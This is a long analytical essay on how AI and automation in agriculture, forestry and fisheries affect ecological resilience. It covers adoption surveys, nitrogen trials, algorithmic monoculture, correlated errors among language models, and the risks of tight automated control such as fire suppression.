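Galaz and colleagues used Crunchbase, a database of technology companies and investors, to find 1,114 companies that developed sensors, robots, connected devices or AI-supported analysis for farming, forestry, fishing and fish farming. Farming was the most prominent sector, and investment was heaviest in China and the United States. The count is a reasonable first look at what investors hoped to sell, but it doesn't measure how many hectares people managed with these technologies.

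The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) surveys farms about their technology every two years. In its *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025), 22 percent of farms had used precision agriculture in the previous twelve months, down from 27 percent in 2023. The share also fell in states with extensive large-scale cropping, from 54 to 42 percent in Iowa and from 55 to 41 percent in Nebraska, though it rose from 32 to 36 percent in Minnesota. RFD-TV's *Southern Farmers Expand Online Buying, Reassess Precision Ag Tools* links the decline to tighter margins. Whatever the cause, the decline counts against the claim that automation is spreading rapidly across farmland.

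Part of the explanation is that the survey counts farms, and most American farms are small. A farm needs only $1,000 of sales a year to qualify. According to USDA's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology*, 70 percent of large crop farms and 52 percent of midsize farms used automatic steering in 2023. In the early 2000s the rates were in single digits. Adoption is also higher when measured by land. Science Societies reports that in the 2016 maize survey, the 20 percent of farmers who used variable-rate fertilizer farmed 29 percent of the country's maize area. A more recent conservation survey, USDA's *CEAP Highlights 2025*, found that 28 percent of respondents used variable-rate technology. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so they cannot show a trend.

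These numbers are a poor measure of automated decision-making. The question the USDA asks every two years puts drones, satellite-guided steering, electronic ear tags and milking robots into one category. A farmer who sits in the cab while the tractor steers itself counts the same as one who lets a machine set the fertilizer rate. The surveys don't count driverless tractors or weeding robots separately, and most of what they record is better guidance and better record-keeping.

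Advice from language models has spread faster, perhaps because it needs no new equipment. RFD News' *Farm AI Adoption Grows While Trust Questions Remain* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the American farmers and ranchers surveyed by the marketing firm MorganMyers in 2026 had used tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini for their operations. Reports of weekly use differ. Iowa Capital Dispatch's *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields* puts it at 48 percent of all respondents, while RFD News puts it at nearly half of those who had tried the tools, which would be about 36 percent of all respondents. Only 24 percent said they at least somewhat trusted the recommendations, and 45 percent were uncomfortable with letting AI influence decisions.

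Other farmers seem less interested. Purdue University's *High Input-Cost Concerns Continue to Weigh on Farmer Sentiment* (2026) asked 400 American farmers in June about the main benefit of AI or data-driven tools, and 52 percent saw no meaningful benefit. About 63 percent thought the tools' recommendations would sometimes be difficult to follow, and another 22 percent thought they often would be. Together, the surveys suggest that American farmers commonly consult chatbots but that most still make their own decisions.

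### Forests, fish and the people who watch them

In forestry, software can turn satellite images into a map of tree species and timber volume and recommend which stand to thin, and a harvester can carry out the plan, but the forester may then wait decades to find out whether the advice was good. In fish farming, a camera in a sea cage can track how eagerly the fish eat, software can adjust the feeder within minutes, and the farmer can weigh the result within months. This faster feedback makes fish farming much easier to automate well, at least as far as the fish in the cage are concerned. The effects on the surrounding water are easily left out of the data, as are the effects of the maize field on the river below it.

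Wild fish are even harder to monitor, because most of them are never seen. Catch records cover only the places where boats go, so they have the same weakness as bird counts made from the road. The biodiversity expert interviewed by Schön and colleagues said that countries and fishers also withhold data because the data are worth money and could affect their European Union quotas. A model for setting catches would therefore have to be trained on incomplete data.

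There is less evidence of use in forestry and fisheries than on farms. Galaz and colleagues cite a market forecast that precision forestry would grow from $3.9 billion in 2019 to $6.1 billion by 2024, but a forecast is weak evidence of sales, and weaker evidence of use. They also refer to early work on underwater robots for conservation and on software that tracks illegal wildlife trade.

Of the uses of AI in these sectors, monitoring should worry resilience researchers least. A model that detects a new clearing in a protected forest, or a boat in a prohibited area, directs inspectors to the site but leaves the decision to them. To reduce illegal logging or fishing, the agency also needs patrols that can reach the site and courts that will convict. Before crediting the software with any reduction, it needs to compare the area with similar places that had no alerts. Accurate data can also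 help people do harm. The biodiversity expert would not want a public map to show the GPS position of an extremely rare animal, because somebody would go and shoot it.

### What the tools can do in a good trial

The strongest evidence for precision farming comes from experiments. *Crop sensors outdo farmers at choosing nitrogen rates* (2011) covers more than 50 demonstration projects on Missouri farms between 2004 and 2008. Compared with the farmers' own rates, sensor-based rates raised maize yields by almost two bushels per acre, or roughly 125 kilograms per hectare. They also cut excess nitrogen, the nitrogen applied but not removed in the harvested grain, by 25 percent. Because this excess is only part of the nitrogen applied, total fertilizer use fell by less than a quarter. The small yield gain shows that the sensors did not save nitrogen by underfertilizing the crop.

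Basso and Antle propose using several years of yield records to divide each field into areas that always yield well, areas that always yield badly and areas that vary from year to year, then fertilizing each according to what its plants can use. They calculate that this could cut nitrogen use in the US Midwest by as much as 36 percent, or 65 kilograms per hectare, compared with spreading the same amount everywhere. This upper estimate assumes that farmers follow the method, which they have not done on anything like that scale.

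Smaller reports also suggest that farmers can save on fertilizer. In the University of Vermont's *Precision Payoff*, one grower who varied the nitrogen rate spent less on fertilizer and kept the same yield, though the project lost data from several other fields because of problems with yield monitors. Precision Conservation Management, a programme that advises American farmers, reports in *Farmers who applied less nitrogen made $65 more per acre in 2025* that those who used more than 200 pounds per acre (about 224 kilograms per hectare) were generally less profitable than those who kept to the recommended range. Farmers on poor land may both apply more and earn less, so the comparison does not prove that cutting back would raise their profits, but it is evidence against the idea that high rates make business sense.

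*Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (University of Nebraska–Lincoln, 2026) describes a farm management competition in which researchers used ChatGPT-4o to plan a crop from start to finish, alongside experienced growers with similar plots. Its plot finished in the top third for yield, significantly above the average for the farmers' plots, but used irrigation water less efficiently than average. The model had no data on the cost of irrigation, so it could not weigh water use against yield. It also lacked live weather forecasts and information on differences within the field. The researchers sometimes adjusted its advice.

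Much better models have appeared since GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and the yield result would probably be easy to repeat. The water result is more interesting. The model did well on yield, which everyone measures, but worse on water use, which its data left out, and a more capable model given the same incomplete data could well do the same. However, this was one plot in one contest, and missing data are often easy to add.

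In a test of advice for poorer countries, the agricultural research institute BISA compared four chatbots' fertilizer recommendations with standard practice and found them highly inconsistent. Some recommended too much nitrogen and too little phosphorus and potassium. The chatbots also often left out the instruction to split the fertilizer into several doses, which helps the crop absorb it. DeepSeek came closest to standard practice, followed by ChatGPT. The disagreement among chatbots is a nuisance to farmers, but it means they don't all make the same mistake.

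### Savings that farmers spend

Savings have been much smaller on ordinary farms than in trials, which researchers usually supervise closely. Basso and Antle, citing USDA research from 2016, report that American farms with precision technology were on average only slightly more profitable than other farms and used only marginally less fertilizer and other inputs.

Houser's study helps to explain why. In 2017 he surveyed growers in Illinois, Indiana, Michigan and Ohio about the nitrogen they had used on their largest maize field in the previous season. About 26 percent sent back usable answers, and he had 2,573 responses after excluding farms that used manure. He wanted to know whether farmers who split their nitrogen into more applications during the growing season used less of it overall. They should be able to, because less nitrogen is wasted when it is applied as the plants need it. Some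 field studies have found that well-timed applications allow cuts of around 40 percent without loss of yield.

Instead of the expected saving, he found that each additional application was associated with an average of 2.4 kilograms more nitrogen per hectare, in a statistical model designed to account for other influences on the rate. The increase is small, little more than one percent of the typical Midwestern rate of about 180 kilograms per hectare implied by Basso and Antle's figures. In earlier interviews by Houser and a colleague, many farmers said they used extra applications to replace nitrogen lost in heavy rain and to make sure the crop had plenty.

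This association comes from a single season, and the high rate may partly be the cause, since a farmer who has already decided on a high rate has more reason to split it. The practice also concerns timing and involves no AI. The finding is still among the best evidence available for how farmers use a more efficient method once they have it. Houser adds that of 174 studies on the adoption of such practices, only about a tenth examined what happened afterwards.

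The higher nitrogen rates resemble the rebound effects in the German framework. In the extreme case, which economists call the Jevons paradox, total use goes up. Houser cites research by Sanderson and Hughes (2019), who found that farmers tended to use more water after adopting more efficient irrigation equipment, because they had to expand production to pay for it. The food policy expert in the German case study could imagine AI "supercharging" the Jevons paradox in agriculture. That is a guess, but the irrigation finding is a concrete reason to take it seriously.

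The same finding suggests that charging farmers for nitrogen pollution, or limiting it, would give them a reason to take the saving that the sensors offer. Basso and Antle blame the absence of such policies for much of precision farming's poor record. On that view, the risk has less to do with AI than with what farmers earn money for, and a better algorithm would leave most of the problem in place. Randomized trials could test how much depends on the tool and how much on its user. The Precision Nitrogen Project, described in *Leveraging digital agriculture for on-farm testing of technologies*, worked with more than 80 growers to compare nitrogen technologies in repeated strips across commercial fields. That method can isolate a tool's effect on a crop, but to measure its effect on farmers' habits, researchers would have to assign the tool to some farms at random and follow farms with and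 without it for several years.

### Larger fields and simpler landscapes

Galaz and colleagues worry that automation will simplify landscapes. This depends on large farms, which gain most from the machines, adopting them first, lowering their costs and buying out their neighbours. Big machines also work best in long, straight rows, which gives the owner a reason to remove hedges, merge fields and grow fewer kinds of crops.

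The evidence for the first steps is good. Agriculture Dive, a trade publication, reports from USDA research that 70 percent of large American farms used automatic steering, compared with 9 percent of small ones. The researchers thought larger farms could benefit more from such tools even apart from the cost. Larger farms also use chatbots more, according to RFD News, though a chatbot costs little and 82 percent of American farms have a smartphone, so money for machinery is clearly not the only barrier. The gap may matter more outside rich countries. Galaz and colleagues cite estimates that small-scale fisheries and coastal communities employ some 37 million people and small forestry businesses another 41 million. Companies selling these tools are unlikely to serve most of these people first.

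The later steps are much less certain. Large farms buy more technology, but this does not show that technology makes farms larger. American farms were consolidating long before machine learning, partly because of cheap credit, subsidies and farmers retiring without heirs. Researchers could isolate the effect of automation by using satellite images to track field sizes, hedges and crop variety on farms before and after they bought the equipment, and comparing them with similar farms that didn't buy it. When Schön and colleagues returned to the question in late 2025, they still described an incentive to expand monoculture, citing the 2021 paper, and said that large-scale disruption of ecosystems remained unquantified.

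Automation could also make farmland more varied. A map that shows where a field loses money every year gives the farmer a reason to stop planting there. Basso and Antle suggest using the same data that allow precise fertilizing to turn such patches into strips of prairie, perennial energy crops or solar panels with plants growing beneath them. Small robots might also weaken the case for huge fields, if several of them could do the work of one wide machine. Both simplification and greater variety are technically possible, but simplification is likelier where governments do nothing, because the incentive to simplify already exists, while most farmers would need a subsidy or a buyer for the new crop before they planted a prairie strip.

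### What farmers stop knowing

Farmers also know things that no sensor records, such as which corner floods first or which old variety survives a bad year. According to Galaz and colleagues, communities have built up such knowledge over generations, often within social and spiritual customs, and some of it has been important in helping people and ecosystems through hard times. The researchers fear that people will lose this knowledge as software takes over decisions and simpler landscapes leave them less to learn.

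The food policy expert in the German study described how this might happen. A model trained on the main commercial crops offers little advice on indigenous ones, so farmers who rely on it gradually stop growing them, and knowledge of wild plants is lost too. If the service then fails or becomes too expensive, farmers have fewer crops and less knowledge to fall back on. This account is one well-informed person's opinion, so it is weak evidence that such losses are occurring. The American surveys also give some reason to doubt that they are happening quickly there, since farmers who distrust a tool and find its advice hard to follow are unlikely to let it replace their own knowledge. The risk is probably greater for their successors, who may learn to farm with the software already in use.

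Sometimes expertise starts to disappear before AI is introduced, and AI is adopted in response. The biodiversity expert said that specialists who can identify spiders are literally dying out, and that the aim now is to transfer their knowledge to AI before they are gone. This may preserve the ability to identify spiders, provided that someone can still tell when the AI is wrong.

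## Shared algorithms and the loss of response diversity

Farmers who hand decisions to the same software may start to act alike, reducing what ecologists call response diversity. Computer scientists have separately studied what happens when many people rely on the same algorithm, but their work only partly fits the ecological concept.

### Grazers that one storm cannot kill

In *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience*, Elmqvist, Folke and colleagues (2003) defined response diversity as the diversity of responses to environmental change among species that contribute to the same ecosystem function. They thought it especially important when an ecosystem renews and reorganizes itself after a disturbance.

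Small territorial fish and sea urchins graze on algae in one patch of a coral reef, while schools of larger fish graze over a much wider area. If a local storm kills the animals that cannot leave, the roaming fish still keep the algae down. Walker, Crépin and colleagues (2023) use this case in *Response Diversity as a Sustainability Strategy* to explain why it matters how far a species roams as well as what it eats.

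A reef with five species of algae-eating urchin and no roaming fish would have redundancy, but no response diversity to a storm that kills all five. Adding a dozen species of plankton-eating fish would increase the reef's variety, but neither its redundancy nor its response diversity in controlling algae, because those fish don't eat algae. Response diversity also depends on the disturbance, since roaming fish help after a local storm but not against a fleet that hunts large fish.

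Walker and colleagues also apply response diversity to societies, and warn that it can be "false". For example, a household that fishes and also sells and repairs fishing gear has several sources of income, but all of them fail if the fish disappear. Their banking example is closest to the problem with algorithms. Before the crisis of 2007–2008, individual banks spread their risks, but many used similar risk models to do so. This gave each bank more ways to cope with a shock but left the banking sector as a whole with fewer.

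Ecologists can measure response diversity by comparing traits that affect how species cope with a disturbance, such as heat tolerance, and calculating how widely the species differ. They can also record how each species' numbers vary with conditions in the field, or grow species under a range of conditions and compare the results. If one grazer thrives in warm water and another declines, a hot year changes total grazing less than it changes the grazing by either species.

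There are good theoretical reasons to expect such offsetting to stabilize an ecosystem, but Ross, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-led priorities for a response diversity research agenda in ecology*, call evidence for the mechanism rare. A dominant species that responds badly can outweigh all the others. They surveyed researchers who work on the topic, and of the 69 who replied, 55 percent said the field had no widely accepted definition of response diversity and another 30 percent were unsure. Only 18 percent of those invited took part, but there is no obvious reason to expect much more agreement among the rest. Ecology therefore offers a plausible mechanism and some good examples, but no figure that could be applied to farms.

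### Ten advisory services or one

Some arithmetic shows when a shared algorithm makes things worse. Suppose ten districts along a river each have their own fertilizer advisory service. Each service's recommended rate is typically off by 20 kilograms per hectare, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Statisticians call this typical error the standard deviation, *s*, and its square the variance, *s*². The river receives runoff from all ten districts, so the effect on the river depends on the average of the ten errors.

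The variance of an average comes from adding the variances of the individual errors, adding a term for every pair of errors that tend to move together, and dividing by the square of their number. If there are *n* services and every pair has the same correlation *r*, this gives:

variance of the average = *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

With ten independent services, *r* is zero and the variance is 0.10*s*². Most of the errors cancel, and the average is typically off by about 6 kilograms. With a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.64*s*² and the average is typically off by 16 kilograms. Adding more services would hardly help, because at that correlation the variance never falls below 0.6*s*².

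Now suppose that one shared service replaces all ten. Its errors do not cancel out across farms, so the river gets their full variance. The shared service is still better for the river than ten correlated services if that variance is below 0.64*s*², which means a typical error below 16 kilograms, or 20 percent less than a local service's. If the ten had been independent, the shared service would have had to cut the typical error by about two thirds. The case against a shared model therefore depends heavily on how independent the alternatives were, and farmers who already buy advice from fertilizer dealers with similar incentives are not very independent.

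A shared service whose typical error falls between the two thresholds improves the advice in every district but raises the river's average error. If its typical error is 18 kilograms, for example, each district has good reason to switch, but the river's average error rises from 16 kilograms to 18. An audit of any one district would still find an improvement.

### What the variance leaves out

The formula assumes that the services' recommendations centre on the right rate. If all ten services are biased upwards by 15 kilograms, their average is too, even if the rest of their errors are uncorrelated.

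It also doesn't account for thresholds. Suppose that each district has its own lake, which turns turbid if farmers overapply by more than 30 kilograms per hectare, and that the errors follow a bell curve. The table compares three arrangements, with the shared service set at the break-even point of 16 kilograms.

| Source of advice | Typical error in each district | Typical error of the average | Chance that a given lake turns | Lakes lost on average | Chance of losing all ten |
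|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent services | 20 kg | 6 kg | 6.7% | 0.67 | almost zero |
| Ten services with correlation 0.6 | 20 kg | 16 kg | 6.7% | 0.67 | 0.2% |
| One shared service | 16 kg | 16 kg | 3.0% | 0.30 | 3.0% |

On average, the shared service loses fewer than half as many lakes as the ten correlated services, but it is about 17 times as likely to lose them all. The variance of the average is the same for both arrangements. Which one is better depends on whether losing the tenth lake does more harm than losing the first. It probably does if towns can borrow water from a neighbouring lake while theirs recovers, and if fish and plants recolonize from healthy lakes nearby. If the harm from losing one lake doesn't depend on the state of the others, the shared service is better.

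Correlations between pairs are also not enough to determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose that three services each give bad advice in half of all seasons, and that any two are both wrong in a quarter of them, as they would be if they were independent. If all three are independent, they all fail in one season out of eight. But suppose instead that there are four equally common kinds of season, one in which all three fail and three in which only one fails, a different one each time. The individual and paired failure rates are the same, but all three services fail together in one season out of four.

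Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and looks for the effect in 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2 percent), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only 2.3 percent. Seventeen cases is few, and a few mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern. Still, anyone who estimated the risk of joint failure from pairs alone would have put it too low in this sample.

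The hardest omission to repair is that of unprecedented conditions, because people estimate both *s* and *r* from past ones. Two services may disagree in ordinary springs because they weigh soil tests differently, then make the same mistake in a drought worse than any in their records. Their low correlation in ordinary years would not predict this. Response diversity is valuable mainly in years that nobody has data for, so researchers cannot measure it from past errors.

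### From shared algorithms to shared outcomes

Algorithmic monoculture, the danger that Sandberg saw in shared algorithms, entered computer science largely through *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. In its model, as Hedden and Raghavan summarize it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), two firms take turns hiring one person each from the same pool. Each can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate one available to both. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm hires the next candidate on a list that may already have been wrong about the first candidate, whereas its own ranking would add new information. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet the two people hired are on average worse than if both firms had used their own rankings. The shared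 fertilizer service with the 18-kilogram error has the same structure.

A year later, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked whether algorithmic monoculture leads to homogenization, the growing similarity of outcomes. They proposed a way to measure the extent to which separate systems reject the same individuals. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, describe this work as supporting the hypothesis that systems with shared components, such as the same pre-trained model, are more likely to fail the same people.

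### How alike are the models' mistakes?

Language models made the question easier to study, because researchers can give hundreds of them the same test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results for 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

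Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may make fewer errors but share more of the ones that remain. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A farmer who used one to check the other would be unlikely to catch an error that both made.

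Other tests give correlations close to the one in the fertilizer example. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different small models made rough estimates of quantities, and their errors had a correlation of 0.591. By the formula above, 30 estimates from different models are then worth about 1.65 independent ones. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports that 17 models answering questions about images have the statistical weight of fewer than three independent voters.

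Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even higher correlation, 0.77 on average, between the errors of three older models that forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. That number probably overstates the problem, because Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, scored as 0 or 1, from the forecast. By this method, two forecasters who knew nothing about the future and always answered 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors.

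Similar software can still produce varied work. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave two AI agents data that 73 teams of researchers had already used to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Across 20 runs, the agent Codex used methods about as diverse as the human teams did. Claude Code tried nearly three times as many versions of the analysis. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones, although on one composite measure both differed from the human results in the same direction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that coding assistants make programmers' style more uniform while their approaches to a problem stay varied. Open-ended tasks leave much more room for such variety than a recommended nitrogen rate, which is a single number.

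The danger may grow as people hand whole tasks to agents. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call it "monoculture collapse" when agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. They list it as a failure mode but do not estimate how often it happens.

### Alike compared with what?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that studies of language models often mistake shared failures on hard questions for monoculture. They reanalysed the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers), this time allowing questions to differ in difficulty. Most of the excess correlation shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative.

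This doesn't settle the matter, because the method has to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If every model has the same blind spot, the method classifies the question as hard and the results don't show the blind spot. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which looked nearly unrelated when analysed alone but correlated with one another when other companies' models were added. They also prove that a flexible enough definition of difficulty can explain away any amount of agreement.

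On the leaderboard with more open models, the study found clusters that matched the models' developers more closely than the type of question, and concluded that some monoculture was present. It could not determine whether monoculture was present on the other leaderboard.

When the models all make the same error, the nitrogen reaches the river whatever the cause, but the best remedy depends on the cause. If the models share a flaw from their training, a district could reduce the risk by choosing a different supplier. If the soil is hard to judge, every supplier's model will get it wrong, and the money would be better spent on soil tests.

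### In defence of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan examine the objections to shared algorithms one at a time, mostly for hiring. They argue that critics are too quick to compare these algorithms with fields planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. They are right, because an analogy cannot show that rejected job applicants are like diseased crops.

The most common objection to shared algorithms is that they will shut some people out of every job. A simulation by Kim and colleagues gives this some support. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen at random. But the same kind of gap would appear if the models agreed because some applicants really were unsuitable.

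Hedden and Raghavan make the more basic point that a shared algorithm may change who goes without a job, but doesn't increase the number of people who do. If there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten will be left without work whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. A candidate whom one firm rejects can be next in line at another firm with the same ranking, because the first firm has already hired its favourite. They also see no clear reason to expect a shared algorithm to exclude a particular social group more often, unless the available algorithms are already severely biased.

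Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. One reason is the familiar advantage of several independent judgements over one, but they find the effect on learning most compelling. For example, farmers might choose between two varieties of maize, one of which is better in the long run, by planting whichever has the higher average yield in a shared record. If the better variety has a few unlucky seasons early on, everyone abandons it, and no new data arrive to correct the record. If the farmers are split into five groups with separate records, the better variety would have to be unlucky in all five before everyone abandoned it. Hedden and Raghavan prove for a simple two-option model that, over a long enough period, people with one shared record are more likely to end up wrong about which option is better than people with separate records.

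Even a little deviation from an algorithm's recommendations can prevent this. Many online platforms test options that look second best, and some users ignore what the algorithm recommends. American farmers' distrust of software may therefore benefit other farmers, since those who plant less popular varieties generate data that others can use.

Much of this defence depends on the fact that two firms cannot hire the same person for full-time work, so when firms share a ranking, most of them still have to move down the list. Farms face no such limit, and all of them can plant the same maize or spread the same excess of nitrogen. Hedden and Raghavan say that where everyone can choose the same option, their result gives a strong reason to prefer several algorithms. Farming is close to this case, where their own argument against monoculture is strongest, even though the crop analogy is a weak argument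 about job applicants.

Competition may help less on farms too. Hedden and Raghavan expect firms to look for good candidates that a shared algorithm has overlooked, because finding one is profitable. A farmer might similarly profit from growing a different crop if everyone else's harvest pushes down the price, but nobody pays a farmer for errors whose effects on the river offset those of the neighbours' errors. Software may also be slower than people to look for an advantage in being different. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments in which language models stayed alike even when the rewards favoured divergence, whereas people began to differ.

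### One model made of many

Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many algorithms into one, called an ensemble, for everyone to use. They simulated a market of 1,000 candidates in which firms could see each candidate's quality only imperfectly. An ensemble that averaged all the firms' estimates led to the best hires. Separate algorithms did slightly worse, and a single ordinary algorithm did worse still. The ensemble uses all the firms' information in every decision, while separate algorithms use only one firm's information in each.

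The fertilizer example gives a similar result. If the ten correlated services pool their recommendations and every district uses the average, each district's typical error falls from 20 kilograms to 16, and the river is no worse off. But the pooled service is the shared service in the table. With it, the districts lose fewer lakes on average but are much more likely to lose all ten together. Pooling preserves the information that came from diversity, but it removes the differences in how districts respond, which ecologists want to protect. Every district would also depend on one system that could fail or go offline.

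Ensembles may also be hard to build. Hedden and Raghavan note that combining the judgement of many hiring managers would require asking all of them, which defeats the purpose of automating the decision. The information that makes one adviser different, such as long experience of a particular valley, may also be expensive to collect. And pooling helps little if the members make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select the correct answer.

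Cohen and colleagues look for ways to use several models without having them all fail on the same cases. The simplest method is to train each model on different data. If each model has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a certain farm, three models trained on independent samples have a 0.1 percent chance of all misjudging it. Independent data cost money, so the researchers ask how much of this protection a developer can get from a single dataset. Part of a model's error comes from random choices made during training, so under certain conditions a developer can reduce joint failures by training several models on the same data with different random choices.

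Retraining a model cannot fix a gap in its data. If an unusual sandy soil occurs on 1 percent of farms, a random survey of 100 farms will miss it about 37 percent of the time, and every model trained on that survey will then have the same blind spot. With 500 farms, the chance falls below 1 percent. These are mathematical results about simplified learning problems, but in practice too, ten companies that buy the same soil survey do not give independent advice. Surveying the neglected farms may do more good than adding an eleventh company.

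### Are farms becoming more alike?

Almost all of this evidence comes from hiring, examinations, forecasts and programming. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) examines the question on farms. It treats each farm as the user of one model and distinguishes the loss from that farm's own error from the additional loss that arises when many farms err together. Using different models on different farms does not make any one farm's advice more accurate, but it can reduce the shared loss. This is the right way to frame the problem for a river shared by many farms. Few studies seem to have measured whether farmers, foresters or fishers made more similar decisions after they adopted AI, and without such measurements the loss of response diversity through algorithms remains a hypothesis.

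The hypothesis holds only if the advice is similar, people follow it, and their actions become less varied as a result. The evidence on each point is mixed. The chatbots in BISA's fertilizer test gave different advice, which counts against the idea that farmers already receive uniform advice. More accurate models might give more similar advice, if Kim and colleagues' finding extends to farming.

People often follow only part of the advice they get. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 South Korean employees chose a pension portfolio and could revise it after an AI recommendation. About 81 percent revised it, but typically by only about half of the recommended adjustment. Following advice halfway can work fairly well. Suppose the ten districts begin with independent errors of 20 kilograms, and each moves halfway towards an equally accurate shared recommendation.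 Each district's typical error falls to 14 kilograms. The average error for the river is about 10 kilograms, compared with 6 if the districts ignored the recommendation and 20 if they copied it.

AI may not influence skilled users much. Spiro examined 179 forecasting questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT, and found no clear sign that the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' errors. But the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The crowd was also considerably more accurate than the models, so its members had little reason to copy them.

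Delegating decisions to AI is more worrying than taking its advice. *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025) reports that people's choices became less diverse when AI agents chose for them. Personalization did not solve this, since people with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices from their agents. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulated a freight market in which AI agents chose carriers. The agents began in extreme agreement, and whether they stayed that way depended on the market's rules. If farms follow the same pattern, tractors that set their own fertilizer rates will reduce variety among farms more than chatbots whose advice farmers only partly trust.

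Researchers could test this by tracking nitrogen rates before and after farmers adopt a tool, and comparing the change with that on similar farms without it. Greater similarity alone would not prove harm, because farms could become more alike by moving closer to the right rate. Strip trials on a sample of the fields would show the right rate, and therefore whether the farms' errors had become more correlated. The study would also have to run long enough to include a severe drought or a new pest, since farms that differ in ordinary years may still all respond the same way in a bad one.

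## Fast automated control and slow ecological change

Software can also weaken an ecosystem that shares nothing with its neighbours by controlling it too tightly. Ecologists worried about human managers doing this long before anyone automated the work. Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, described how an agency first succeeds in holding one quantity steady, such as the supply of timber. This reduces the ecosystem's natural variation and its capacity to absorb a shock. The agency then loses interest in research and monitoring and concentrates on controlling more efficiently, while industry invests as though the success were permanent. When the resource falters, people demand more control.

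### Spraying budworm, putting out fires

Budworm control in the forests of eastern Canada followed most of this pattern. In the 1950s and 1960s managers sprayed insecticide from aircraft, and Holling credits them with saving the pulp and paper industry in the short term. Fewer trees died, and companies built more mills. But a moderate infestation persisted, and the partly protected foliage became more uniform over larger areas. The forest could now support a worse outbreak than anyone had seen. Spraying also became more expensive as oil prices rose, and the public objected to the pesticides. In the late 1970s an inventory in New Brunswick found too little wood to supply the existing mills.

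The case can't show how much of the wood shortage came from spraying, because there was no comparable record of New Brunswick without spraying and earlier logging had also reduced the stock of wood. The case ended in reform of the province's forest licensing rather than in ruin, and Holling came to see the pathology as a phase that a crisis can end.

Fire suppression is better studied. Putting out fires lets dead wood and undergrowth build up, which makes later fires harder to stop. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes another effect that occurs even without this build-up, because crews can extinguish mild fires but not extreme ones, so the fires that remain are mostly extreme. According to *The fire suppression bias*, the US Forest Service stops nearly 99 percent of fires before they reach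 300 acres (about 120 hectares), and the rest account for 98 percent of the area burned.

Almost every landscape has some fire suppression, so Kreider and colleagues simulated thousands of fires under identical conditions and varied only the level of suppression. With maximum suppression, the share of each wildfire that burned at high severity was on average more than twice as large as with no suppression. The rise in average severity equalled the effect of 102 years of drying under a high-emissions climate scenario. As the simulated climate dried, the area burned each year doubled every 14 years with maximum suppression and every 39 years without it.

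Suppression still reduced the total area burned, which is what most people living near a forest care about. Another simulated policy put more effort into stopping the fiercer fires that crews could still stop, and let more of the mild ones burn. Under that policy, the share burning at high severity was about 17 percent lower than with no suppression. In this simulation, the harm therefore came from which fires crews chose to fight, and changing that choice removed much of it.

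### What an optimizing algorithm would change

Suppose a fire agency lets an algorithm use cameras and weather data to decide where crews go, and rewards it for keeping this season's burned area small. The algorithm would do best by sending crews to every fire they could put out, mostly mild ones. Better cameras would help crews put out more fires, but the fires that survived would be more extreme. If the agency instead rewarded the algorithm for limiting severe damage over thirty years, its predictions could help crews decide which fires to leave alone.

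Human agencies also control ecosystems imperfectly, because budgets run out, crews arrive late, and rangers sometimes let a remote fire burn. Some natural variation survives by accident as a result, and an algorithm that corrected every small deviation would remove it. This difference is plausible, but it needs field data before anyone bases policy on it.

Cox (2016), in *The pathology of command and control*, combines Holling and Meffe's argument with two related works and breaks it into steps. In the central step, managers reduce a complicated system to one or two outputs they can measure, then reshape the system to fit. They neglect whatever they don't measure, even when those outputs depend on it. Cheap sensors and machine learning could help by letting managers measure more, but not if the extra data all serve the same narrow goal.

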